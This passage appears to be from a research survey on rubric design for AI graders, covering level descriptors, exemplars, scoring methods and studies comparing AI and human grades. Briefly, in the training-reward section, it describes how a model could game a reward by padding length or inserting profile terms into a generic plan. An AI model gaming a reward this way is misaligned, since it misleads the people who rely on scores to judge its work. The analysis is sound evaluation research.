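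| Score 1 | Ignores or belittles the distress |
| Score 2 | Mentions the distress but moves on at once |
| Score 3 | Reassures the patient without asking what frightens her |
| Score 4 | Asks what frightens her but offers no help with it |
| Score 5 | Asks what frightens her and offers a way to get help tonight |
| Output | A short explanation, then a whole number from 1 to 5 |

Kim and colleagues used an early and influential version of this layout in 2023 to train Prometheus, a language model for grading text. Its training data contained 1,000 rubrics, most written by GPT-4, each with a description for every score from 1 to 5. BiGGen Bench, a 2024 test of language models by many of the same researchers, has a separate rubric for each of its 765 questions. A rubric for a single question can specify what a good answer must contain, as the benchmark answers in a structured interview do.

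Newer prompts vary these parts. In *BenGER* (2026), which tests legal reasoning in German law, the grader gets the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, in that order, and isn't told who wrote the candidate's solution. In *RECITE* (2026), which covers the rules on who may join a clinical trial, the grader scores a proposed rule from 0 to 4 on how closely it matches a target text. A 2 means partial correspondence with "notable gaps", and a 3 means good correspondence with "minor differences". The grader still has to decide which gaps are notable. Because these descriptors measure closeness to the target, a proposal that improves on a poor target would also lose points.

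### How many scores need a description?

In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe every score. They tested whether a language model playing a particular person behaves as that person's self-description suggests. The model answers 18 open questions, three for each of six traits, and another model scores the answers.

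Each question has its own rubric. In a rubric for assertiveness, a 1 is for someone who almost never states a view, a 3 is for someone who states a view and then lets others decide, and a 5 is for someone who keeps pushing for their preference when others disagree. Neighboring levels differ in something a reader can look for in the answer.

The prompt also includes instructions to ignore vivid writing and length, quote three to five passages as evidence, and look for shortcomings before giving an answer a fairly high score. The last instruction resembles the early rater training against leniency, so a lower average score wouldn't show that the instruction makes the grader more accurate.

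*PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes only scores 5, 3 and 1. Its system plans programming lessons for learners with different backgrounds, and language models judge the plans. On the skill dimension, a plan earns a 5 if every stage suits the learner, a 3 if one stage doesn't, and a 1 if two or more don't. Scores 2 and 4 are for plans in between, but no number of unsuitable stages falls between these anchors. To give a 4, a grader has to consider something else, such as how poorly the one stage suits the learner.

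The published prompt for this rubric also asks for a final score from 1 to 10, although the rubric runs from 1 to 5. If a grader received both, a score of 5 could mean an excellent plan or a middling one.

*VoirDire* (2026) includes a ten-point scale for reviewing research papers. Only some scores have descriptions, and the grader can give a 2, 4, 7 or 9 to papers that fall between them. Byerly found no significant loss of accuracy when human raters had examples at only three of five points, but a language model might interpret the points without examples differently than people do.

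The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open multilingual language models, describes using a language model as a judge with a descriptor for every score. Without descriptors, a grader has to supply its own idea of a 2 or a 4. But according to the report, five distinct levels were hard to define and sometimes too fine even for experts, so some of the rubrics became yes-or-no decisions. The hospital rubric above has a similar weakness, because a reply with a single kind sentence could fit both the 2 and the 3.

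*PersistBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots misuse what they remember about their users, set its number of levels by experiment. Three models scored 30 samples on scales with five to ten points. They agreed most on the five-point scale, all giving the same score to 40% of the samples. This is weak evidence for using five points. With 30 samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure runs from about 25% to 58%. Exact agreement is also easier on a shorter scale, since three graders choosing at random would all agree 4% of the time with five points and 1% of the time with ten. The experiment also measured agreement among the models, not accuracy.

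Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present software for rubrics that mix yes-or-no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories. They tested it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels also generated by a language model. Google's Gemini-3-Flash matched the label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy. On the four criteria with ordered levels, it matched exactly 38% to 58% of the time and was within one level 85% to 93% of the time.

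A grader with only two options is more likely to agree by chance, so these figures don't show that yes-or-no criteria are more reliable in general. When the researchers used kappa to allow for chance, naturalness, an ordered criterion, scored 0.72 and factual accuracy scored 0.64, though the two values come from different versions of the statistic. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend yes-or-no criteria where there is a defensible threshold and ordered levels where the differences between levels are meaningful.

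### Comparison with the 1963 procedure

*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly bases its rubric on behaviorally anchored rating scales. GPT-4o uses six criteria, such as urgency and clarity, to score comments that surgeons make to trainees during operations. The data consist of 4,210 transcribed comments.

| Step | Smith and Kendall (1963) | Surgical-feedback grader (2026) |
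|---|---|---|
| Choosing the dimensions | Future users of the scale name and define them | Five runs of GPT-4o propose criteria, each after reading 50 real comments |
| Writing the anchors | Future users write examples of behavior | GPT-4o writes descriptions and examples for scores 1, 3 and 5, and researchers add some real comments |
| Retranslation | A second group assigns each example to a dimension | None described |
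| Scale values | Judges rate each example, and its average sets its position | The prompt fixes the positions in advance |

The researchers did test the dimensions. GPT-4o scored the comments on all 27 criteria that the five runs proposed, and the researchers grouped the criteria that produced similar scores. Sprecher used factor analysis on ratings of engineers for much the same purpose. The grouping also revealed a problem that could not be seen from the criteria's names. Each run had proposed a criterion about clarity, but four of these five criteria produced scores much like those for whether a comment gave the trainee something to do.

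The anchors had no comparable test. The comment that something "should have been further distal" (farther along, away from the center of the body) appears, with slight changes in wording, as an example of a 1 for urgency, actionability and timeliness. Retranslation would probably remove it. Repeating the example doesn't help a grader tell the three criteria apart, but it does less harm here than on an appraisal form, because a 1 on these scales means the quality is absent, and one comment can lack several qualities.

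Also, no one checked whether independent judges would rate the examples for a 3 as a 3. An example can fall well below its intended score, as Finley's "high" example of a compliment did. Finley had earlier placed his level descriptors without this check too.

The project did check GPT-4o's scores against those of two people with surgical knowledge, starting with 30 practice comments. Where both people gave the same score and GPT-4o gave a different one, the researchers added the comment to the rubric as an example. This is similar to frame-of-reference training. On 30 new comments, agreement between GPT-4o and the human average ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.54 for timeliness to 0.79 for actionability. Wen and colleagues accepted their grader only after it reached a kappa of at least 0.65 with human annotators in a pilot on 100 cases. Such pilots can expose a bad anchor only if it affects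 enough of the scores.

The surgical rubric is unusual in having specific examples. The rubrics of *RECITE*, Zhang and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues consist of level descriptors written without first collecting critical incidents. *Taming Variability* (2025) uses exemplars instead. Its grader scores short answers from 0 to 100, and the prompt includes a low, a medium and a high example to keep the scores from bunching together.

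### A rater with the whole text in view

An AI grader, unlike a head nurse filling in a yearly appraisal, doesn't have to rely on memory or predict behavior, because the response is in its prompt. When the prompt also asks for quotations, as Zhang and colleagues' does, anyone can check whether they appear in the response.

The text may still lack the information a criterion requires. Kocielnik and colleagues' grader had no access to video or tone of voice. Timeliness depends on whether a comment came during the trainee's action, which a single transcribed line often can't show. Timeliness had the lowest agreement of any criterion, both between the two human raters (0.44) and between the humans and GPT-4o.

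A grader that has the whole text still has to decide how to combine its parts. An essay with one excellent paragraph and three weak ones may fit several descriptors at once, just as the nurse with ten crying patients matched four different anchors.

AI graders can interpret the same descriptors differently. Kocielnik and colleagues had two other models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-Next, score all the comments with the finished rubric. Their average kappas with GPT-4o were 0.53 and 0.60, respectively, and Mistral's was only 0.25 for encouragement, though about 90% of the two models' scores were within one point of GPT-4o's. Random variation is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because two runs of GPT-4o on the same comments agreed almost perfectly. The researchers suspect that each model interprets encouragement differently, and they advise rechecking a rubric against human raters whenever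 the grading model changes.

### Getting a number from the model

The simplest method is to use the number the model writes. Kocielnik and colleagues did this with the temperature set to 0, which makes the model nearly always choose the most likely next word. Zhang and colleagues ran their grader three times on each answer and took the mean.

Another method uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score. Liu and colleagues popularized it in *G-Eval* (2023). The final score is the sum of every score multiplied by its probability:

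score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5).

Suppose the hospital's grader assigns these probabilities to two replies.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.63 |
| Reply B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.18 |

The grader gives both replies a 4 when it answers once at temperature 0, but the weighted score shows that it rates B higher. Averaging three runs could also show this, but not reliably, because the standard error of the mean is 0.52 for reply A, nearly as large as the 0.55 gap between the replies. Three runs on reply A might give 4, 3 and 4, for a mean of 3.67, or 5, 4 and 4, for a mean of 4.33.

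Ties like this are common. Rao and Callison-Burch, citing *G-Eval*, report that graders may give most texts the same score, such as a 3, and write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. But the weighted score requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. It also helps little if the model writes an explanation first, because the model then often puts nearly all the probability on one score. Any average also treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which is untested if the descriptors have no measured scale values.

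Combining several runs of a model can reduce random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined three or five runs of Gemini-3-Flash, the share of exact matches rose by at most 1.1 percentage points. A panel of three different models did worse than Gemini alone, with 57.1% exact matches against 60.4%, presumably because the other two models were much weaker.

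The developer's use of the score determines which grading errors matter. *BenGER* converts the scores for separate dimensions into a total out of 100 and sets the pass mark at 50. A grader that scores answers five points too high would therefore pass answers that deserve a 45.

### Level scores as a training reward

Developers also use AI graders to train other models. The model in training writes several responses to the same prompt, the grader scores them, and the training makes the better responses more likely. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimization, each response is compared with the others in its group:

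A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Here r is the response's score and A is its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. If four responses deserve 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean is 2.5, the standard deviation is 1.12, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A grader that scores every response one point too high gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, which produces the same advantages, so constant leniency has no effect here, though it would matter for a pass mark.

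Uniform leniency cancels out in training only if the scale has room for the extra point. Suppose four responses deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5. A grader that is one point too generous gives them 3, 4, 5 and 5, because the scale stops at 5, and training no longer favors the best response over the second best. Leniency toward only one kind of response doesn't cancel out either. If the grader adds a point for length, the model learns to write longer replies.

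If all four responses get a 4, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This can happen often with a five-point scale. If each response independently has an 80% chance of getting a 4, the chance that all four get one is 41%. With eight responses, it falls to 17%.

Probability-weighted scores break most ties, but dividing by the standard deviation can then make a tenth of a point count as much as a whole point, even if the tenth is only noise. The last response gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the four scores are 4, 4, 4 and 5 or 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1.

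Itemized criteria can also separate responses that deserve the same overall grade. Seven yes-or-no criteria with equal weights allow eight totals, and unequal weights allow more. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) compared itemized criteria with a single graded score. A language model wrote a list of weighted criteria for each training question in medicine and science. In one version the grader checked each criterion and the results were added up, while in another it read the whole list and gave one overall score.

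Training with the lists of criteria worked better than training with a single score from a grader that had no criteria. It worked best when the grader used the list to give one overall score, so much of the benefit seems to come from having specific criteria for each question, whether or not the grader scores them separately. The grader without criteria used a plain scale, so the comparison doesn't show whether itemized criteria are better than a careful description of every score.

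In 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model on prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each. Its average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 out of 1. This probably overstates the gain, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten saved versions of the model. When a different grader scored newly generated responses, the gain was only 0.023 and was not statistically significant. The experiment also did not compare itemized criteria with a single graded score.

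Wen and colleagues used AI graders only to build the dataset and evaluate the results, and calculated the training reward with fixed rules. One rule measures how many terms from the learner's profile appear in the lesson plan. A model can satisfy it by inserting those terms into a generic plan, but that plan would earn only a 1 for personalization on the rubric they used to select training examples.

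## Do level descriptors bring AI grades closer to human grades?

Written criteria usually bring an AI grader's scores closer to human scores, but long descriptions of each score seem to help little more than short ones. Scored examples have helped some models and not others. Most of the experiments used models from 2024, which are now well behind the best, and few tested the level descriptors separately from the rest of the prompt.

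An AI grader's scores can also move closer to human scores without becoming more accurate. In several of these experiments, the human graders used the same rubric as the AI grader. If a hospital's nurses score replies with a rubric that rewards length, giving the AI grader that rubric will bring its scores closer to theirs, even if long replies are worse for patients.

### Removing the criteria

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested how removing parts of a standard grading prompt changed the scores. It used BiGGen Bench, in which each question has its own rubric and a reference answer that deserves a 5. Two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, scored each response five times. The table shows how strongly the average of the five scores correlated with human scores.

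| What the prompt contained | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation by 0.075 when the prompt still included the reference answer and by 0.151 when it didn't. Llama's fell by 0.086 and 0.235, respectively. The criteria and the reference answer therefore seem to provide some of the same information. For example, if the reference answer is an experienced nurse's reply in which she asks what frightens the patient, the grader can partly infer that asking matters.

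These losses aren't due only to removing the level descriptors. Yamauchi and colleagues use "criteria" to mean both the statement of what to judge, such as "Does the reply deal with the patient's distress?", and the descriptions of the five scores. A grader without either has to guess what to judge as well as what each score means. Comparisons between a full Smith-Kendall scale and an off-the-shelf form had the same problem.

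GPT-4o was just as consistent without the criteria. Krippendorff's alpha across its five scores was 0.908 with them and 0.909 without, so it apparently applied its own standard about as consistently as the rubric. A check of consistency alone would not have revealed the loss of agreement with people.

This stability depended on GPT-4o writing an explanation before each score. When it gave only a number, removing the criteria reduced alpha from 0.912 to 0.818. Explanations barely changed the correlation with human scores when the prompt was complete (0.664 without them and 0.666 with them), but they raised it from 0.422 to 0.487 when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer. Perhaps a model that has to explain its score comes up with its own criteria.

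Averaging several scores also raised the correlation with human scores. With the complete prompt, the correlation was 0.635 for a single GPT-4o score at temperature 0 and 0.666 for the average of its five scores. This gain of 0.031 is about two-fifths of the gain from adding the criteria, and averaging requires no rubric writing.

### Describing only the lowest and highest scores

An endpoint-only rubric describes only the lowest and highest scores. In the hospital's version, a response that earns a 1 would ignore or belittle the patient's distress, and one that earns a 5 would ask what frightens her and offer a way to get help tonight. The grader would have to decide what deserves a 2, 3 or 4.

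Yamauchi and colleagues tested such rubrics by removing some of the score descriptions and keeping the statement of what to judge. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores of the versions tested, though it was barely better than describing all five, and the scores stayed consistent. They concluded that developers should reconsider whether the middle scores need descriptions.

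This is the most direct test of level descriptors among these experiments, because the dimension stayed the same. But correlation can be high even when scores in the middle of the scale are wrong. Suppose five replies deserve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a grader with an endpoint-only rubric gives them 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The correlation is 0.94, although three of the five scores are a point too high. These errors may not matter to a developer who only wants to rank chatbots, but if the pass mark is 4, a reply that deserves a 3 passes.

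Middle descriptions can also record a decision that no one could infer from the descriptions of the highest and lowest scores. In the hospital's full rubric, a reply that reassures the patient without asking what frightens her gets a 3. A grader given only those two descriptions could reasonably give it a 2, since the reply does nothing about the cause of her distress. Leaving out the middle descriptions therefore matters little if the model would score such replies as the hospital does, and matters more if the hospital's standard is unusual.

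### Short and long rubrics

Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four 2024 models score 12,100 exam essays by non-native English speakers. One prompt contained the 375-word rubric that the exam's raters had used, another contained a 78-word summary of it, and a third only asked for a rating from 0 to 5. Yoshida compared the results with expert grades using quadratic weighted kappa.

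For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, kappa was significantly higher with the long rubric than with the short one, but by less than 0.01. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference. With 12,100 essays, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. All three models agreed with the experts better with either rubric than with none.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, by contrast, agreed best with the experts without a rubric and worst with the long one, because it gave higher scores as the rubric became more detailed. Yoshida suggests that some models follow instructions less well when the prompt is long, and that a stronger model from the same series might behave differently.

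The experiment tests the effect of the descriptions' length, not whether each score needs a description. Both rubrics describe every score from 0 to 5. In the short version, an essay that scores 3 "covers the topic but lacks depth or clarity". Comparing either rubric with the prompt that has no rubric doesn't isolate the effect of the level descriptors either, because that prompt also leaves out what to look for in an essay.

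The expert grades also had only three levels: low, medium and high. To compare them with the models' ratings, Yoshida counted 4 and 5 as high, 3 as medium, and anything lower as low. A model that gave a 4 to an essay deserving a 5 was therefore counted as correct, so the results couldn't show whether the long rubric helped the models tell a 4 from a 5.

Kappa, a measure of agreement, was only about 0.6, while two experts typically reach 0.8 to 0.9. Lengthening the rubric barely narrowed that gap. The short rubric was cheaper to run because it cut the average prompt for Claude from 1,077 tokens (the word fragments that models process and companies charge for) to 665.

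A language model can also lengthen a rubric by rewriting it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five grading methods on four tasks: student essays, answers to specialized biology questions, AI agents' attempts to order DNA, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests. The graders were five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

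The simplest of the three methods gave the best results overall. It used a single rubric with a description of every possible score. For the essays and the biology tasks, this was the rubric the experts had used. In the second method, a language model rewrote the rubric with more explicit rules, examples and guidance on difficult cases. The third used software that searches for better wording by testing prompts on artificial examples. These two methods often added noise or fitted the artificial examples too closely. A rewritten rubric may also differ from the one the experts had in mind when they set the scores.

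In the report's best-known result, graders using the single rubric had an average error, adjusted for the length of the scale, that was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline graders. This gain comes from using stronger models, because the baselines (versions of Prometheus and a very small OpenAI model) used the same rubrics. The comparison between the five methods is more relevant to rubric design, but it can't show what happens without descriptions, because every version described the scores in some way.

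Dev and colleagues also compared the AI graders with non-experts. Three administrative assistants scored 47 of the essays, and three research assistants scored 48 biology answers. In several cases, an AI grader with the single rubric matched the experts' scores at least as closely as the non-experts did, for less than a thousandth of the cost. The comparison is rough because each task had only three non-expert graders.

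Dev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Murugadoss and colleagues that found more detailed rubrics modestly improve grading. Descriptors can be worth writing even if they don't improve agreement, because they show what a score means. A hospital whose chatbot gets 3s can look up the description and learn that the replies don't ask patients what frightens them.

### Scored examples

Exemplars help train human raters and are easy to include in a prompt. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested them on school essays with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. The original scoring guides came with 10 to 18 scored essays per question. The researchers gave the models either all of these or only three, one with a high score, one with a medium score and one with a low score.

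The table shows Kendall's tau between the models' scores and the human scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the result with all the exemplars.

| Essay question | GPT-4o, all exemplars | GPT-4o, three | Llama, all exemplars | Llama, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: argue for an opinion | 0.437 | 0.387* | 0.576 | 0.571 |
| 4: respond to a story | 0.695 | 0.687* | 0.700 | 0.699 |
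| 6: respond to an excerpt | 0.629 | 0.644* | 0.666 | 0.680* |

Cutting the number of exemplars hurt GPT-4o noticeably on question 1 and very slightly on question 4, but it helped both models on question 6. Only the exemplars for questions 1 and 4 came with explanations of their scores. Question 6 also had a rubric written specifically for it, which may reduce the need for exemplars. With only three questions, the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

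The researchers also had the models score individual criteria, such as organization and word choice, first without exemplars and then with three exemplars and more of the background from the human raters' guides. With these additions, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores rose significantly on all 13 criteria. The average gain was 0.086 on question 1, 0.044 on question 6 and 0.017 on question 4.

The same additions significantly improved Llama's agreement on two of the 13 criteria, reduced it on three and made no significant difference on the other eight. The background information changed along with the exemplars, so GPT-4o's gain may not be due to the exemplars alone.

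Huynh and colleagues compared three exemplars with none on a different task, judging how well chatbots had followed instructions. Tau rose from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the experts had scored only 250 responses, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

Tau may also miss the main benefit of exemplars. The researchers chose it because AI graders and people often use different parts of a scale, and tau depends only on the order of the scores. But an essay already scored 4 is useful mostly because it shows how good a 4 is. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiment with human raters, training with scored performances clearly improved the accuracy of the ratings' overall level. If exemplars correct an AI grader's leniency in the same way, that correction won't change tau.

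Human disagreement also limits how closely any grader can match human scores. Without exemplars, GPT-4o's tau was 0.792 on chatbot responses that all three experts had scored the same, but 0.220 on those that all three had scored differently. A better prompt can't do much about the second group, because the average of three conflicting scores is a poor standard to match.

### Scoring one criterion at a time

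A developer with several criteria can request all the scores at once or each one separately. For the school essays, Huynh and colleagues found that separate requests brought Llama's scores significantly closer to human scores on 11 of 13 criteria. For GPT-4o, separate requests were significantly better on six criteria and worse on four.

The difference was much larger on instruction following. Each instruction came with a list of yes-or-no questions about whether the response met its requirements. When the models answered the whole list at once, they leaned heavily toward "yes", and tau was about 0.17 for both GPT-4o and Llama. When they answered the questions in separate requests, tau was 0.464 for GPT-4o and 0.445 for Llama.

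Even then, both models did worse than when they gave a single overall score from 1 to 5 without exemplars (0.536 and 0.470). Separate requests therefore help if a developer needs a score for each criterion, but they don't justify splitting up an overall judgment. The researchers suspect that counting "yes" answers works poorly because some requirements matter more than others.

Weighting the parts doesn't necessarily solve this. Dev and colleagues had a language model break each rubric into smaller criteria, then used artificial examples to find weights for them. This consistently did worse than scoring with the original rubric in one request. A single overall score also worked best in *Rubrics as Rewards*. However, Dev and colleagues found that checking items one by one might help small models, or any model that has to work through a long list, such as the 22 items for one biology question.

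### A test with current models

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The models rated 501 sentences for sentiment (how positive or negative they were) and 521 for toxicity. The study compared these ratings with the average of 10 human ratings for each sentiment sentence and 15 for each toxicity sentence. All ratings used a scale from 1 to 7.

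Each model used three prompts. The table shows the average distance between the AI and human ratings, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Prompt | Content | Error for sentiment | Error for toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The task and the scale | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Short | More instructions and three scored examples | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Long | Instructions for each anchored value, scoring principles, reasoning steps and more examples | 0.36 | 0.50 |

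The extra detail hardly mattered for sentiment, where Krippendorff's alpha stayed between 0.963 and 0.964. The base prompt already anchored 1 as "very negative", 4 as "neutral" and 7 as "very positive", and a capable model probably needs little more than that to rate sentiment. For toxicity, which the human raters agreed on less, alpha rose from 0.910 with the base prompt to 0.916 with the short one and 0.941 with the long one.

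Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute much of the improvement in toxicity grading to reduced confusion about one scale. They tried each prompt with four number ranges, including −3 to 3. On this range, a harmless remark about the weather should get −3, but 0 looks like the natural score for a neutral sentence. A grader that gives it 0 has scored it three points too high on the seven-point scale. The models overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average with this range. Longer prompts reduced the problem by making clear what the numbers meant.

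Leaving out this range removes most of the improvement in average bias. Across all four ranges, average bias fell from 0.21 points with the base prompt to 0.12 with the long one. Without the awkward range, it fell only from 0.14 to 0.11. But the amount of detail still changed the average error on individual sentences by 0.10 points, compared with 0.12 when the awkward range was included. So the long prompt probably helped with more than a confusing set of numbers.

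The toxicity results also give some reason to doubt that endpoint-only rubrics are always enough. The short toxicity prompt described only the lowest and highest scores, although it included an example in the middle. Agreement improved more between the short and long prompts than between the base and short prompts. This may be partly because the human raters' form described all seven points. A 3, for example, was for noticeable negativity or mild stereotyping. But the long prompt also added examples, principles and reasoning steps, any of which may explain the improvement.

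More detail in the prompt can also make a grader stricter without making it more accurate. In a second task, the models judged whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct. With the base prompt, they made 406 mistakes in 12,000 decisions, accepting about 330 wrong answers and rejecting about 75 correct ones. With the long prompt, they made 475 mistakes, accepting only about 250 wrong answers but rejecting about 225 correct ones.

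The long prompt for this task included an instruction to reject any answer with a critical error, so stricter grading isn't surprising. The standard was also imperfect, because for all but 47 of the questions it was the verdict of a large majority of the graders. Still, overall accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.0%, too little to alert a developer to the change.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts by default. This recommendation suits sentiment and the correct-or-incorrect task, but it is harder to defend for toxicity, where the long prompt reduced average error by about a quarter.

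### Comparison with the human studies

The table lists the main comparisons and what else could explain each result.

| Study and models | Comparison | Effect on agreement with human scores | Other explanations and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamauchi and colleagues, 2024 models | No criteria vs. full criteria, both with a reference answer | Correlation rose from 0.591 to 0.666 (GPT-4o) and from 0.555 to 0.641 (Llama) | The criteria also state what to judge |
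| Yamauchi and colleagues, 2024 models | Scores 1 and 5 described vs. all five | Little difference | Correlation can hide errors in the middle scores |
| Yoshida, 2024 models | 78-word vs. 375-word rubric | Under 0.01 higher for two models, no significant change for one, lower for Gemini | Both rubrics describe every score, and the expert grades have three levels |
| Huynh and colleagues, 2024 models | 10 to 18 exemplars vs. three | With three, GPT-4o fell on two questions and rose on one; Llama rose on one | Explanations and the type of rubric also differed between questions |
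| Huynh and colleagues, 2024 models | Single criteria without and with three exemplars | GPT-4o rose on all 13 criteria; Llama was mixed | The prompt gained background information too |
| Dev and colleagues, 2024–25 models | One rubric vs. rewritten or divided versions | The single rubric did best overall | No version lacked descriptions |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026 models | Minimal vs. detailed prompts | No change for sentiment; alpha rose from 0.910 to 0.941 for toxicity | Examples and reasoning steps came with the anchors, and one scale was confusing |

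Extra description has a small effect on AI grades, and studies of human raters found much the same. In Borman and Dunnette's study, naval officers rated only slightly better with anchors than on plain scales for the same dimensions. Byerly found no significant loss of accuracy when two of five points had no examples. For both AI and human graders, defining the dimension seems to matter at least as much as describing each score, although neither set of experiments separates the two very well.

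Gemini became more generous, and the supervisors in Borman and Vallon's study were also more lenient with anchors. The causes may be unrelated, since the supervisors' scale came from elsewhere and Gemini received the exam's own rubric.

Jonsson and Svingby found that teachers scored more reliably with exemplars or training. GPT-4o's improvement with exemplars fits that finding, but Llama's mixed results don't. Studies of human raters usually report group averages, which can hide raters whose scoring got worse because of the exemplars. A hospital that uses one model for every score can't rely on such an average, because all its scores depend on how exemplars affect that model.

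Level descriptors may add little for AI graders because the model has already learned from its training data what people consider a good essay or a cheerful sentence. The usual explanation for the weak effect of anchors on people, that raters form an opinion before they see the form, doesn't apply to AI graders. If the training data is the reason, descriptors should help most where the people whose scores the model has to match use a standard that differs from what it learned. The difference between sentiment and toxicity is consistent with this, but none of these experiments deliberately compared ordinary standards with unusual ones.

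## Do AI graders repeat the faults found in anchored scales?

AI graders repeat some of the faults found in anchored scales. Models can agree more closely with one another without agreeing more with people, and their scores can shift when a developer changes the scoring range or the rubric's layout. There is also some evidence that they give full credit for work that people consider only partly successful. It is less clear whether an atypical example pulls a model's score toward it, as it did with human raters.

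### Agreement without accuracy

Developers often have several models grade the same response and treat disagreement as a sign of an unclear rubric. One remedy is to rewrite the clauses that the models interpret differently. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this remedy with five graders: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small models from other companies, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

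The study used three datasets that already had human scores. SummEval contains news summaries that experts scored from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. HealthBench contains physicians' yes-or-no verdicts on whether chatbot responses met medical criteria, and USR contains ratings of conversational replies on six qualities. The procedure had four steps.

1. An editor model, Opus 5.5, split the rubrics for SummEval and USR into separate clauses. HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria.
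2. The five graders judged a fifth of the material clause by clause.
3. For each dimension, the editor rewrote the clauses on which the graders disagreed most, up to half of the clauses and never more than five. It saw the disputed responses and the graders' reasons, but no human scores. Some rewritten clauses also gained examples on which all five graders had agreed.
4. The graders scored the rest of the material with the original and edited rubrics.

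As a control, the editor rewrote an equal number of other, randomly chosen clauses in the same way. The experiment used six versions of the rubrics and took 129,770 grading requests.

The table shows the effect of rewriting the disputed clauses, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first two result columns use Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, F1 averaged over "yes" and "no" for HealthBench, and a rank correlation for USR.

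| Dataset | Agreement among graders, compared with the original rubric | Agreement among graders, compared with rewriting other clauses | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
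| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the graders agreed more with one another but not detectably more with the experts. The interval for tau suggests that any gain in agreement with the experts was small, probably no more than about 0.02.

On the other two datasets, neither measure met the criteria that Han and Kim had set in advance. They counted a rise in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero, which rules out the small rise on USR. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was not significant after correction for nine comparisons. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

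On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the other clauses, though the interval for each difference included zero.

The editor could not know which interpretation the human graders had in mind. Suppose the hospital's rubric gives a 5 for "a way to get help tonight". Some graders accept a phone number, while others want the name of a nurse on duty. If the editor chooses the phone number, all five graders will agree, but they will all be wrong if the hospital meant a named nurse. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human scores or the original instructions to decide what they mean.

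McCusker and Hauenstein found something similar in human rater training, where the training content made raters agree more without making them more accurate.

The editor and three of the five graders were Claude models, which may interpret a clause in the same way. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the three small models, which came from different companies, also agreed with each other more on SummEval. Their average weighted kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.65.

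Rewriting a rubric can also greatly reduce graders' agreement with people. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model expanded experts' criteria for judging research reports. The graders' F1 against human verdicts then fell from 0.76 to 0.56 for reports by Google's research system. Han and Kim also tested a single rewrite of each whole rubric, which changed agreement by less than 0.01 on every dataset. Their instructions forbade the editor to add new ideas, which may explain the smaller effect.

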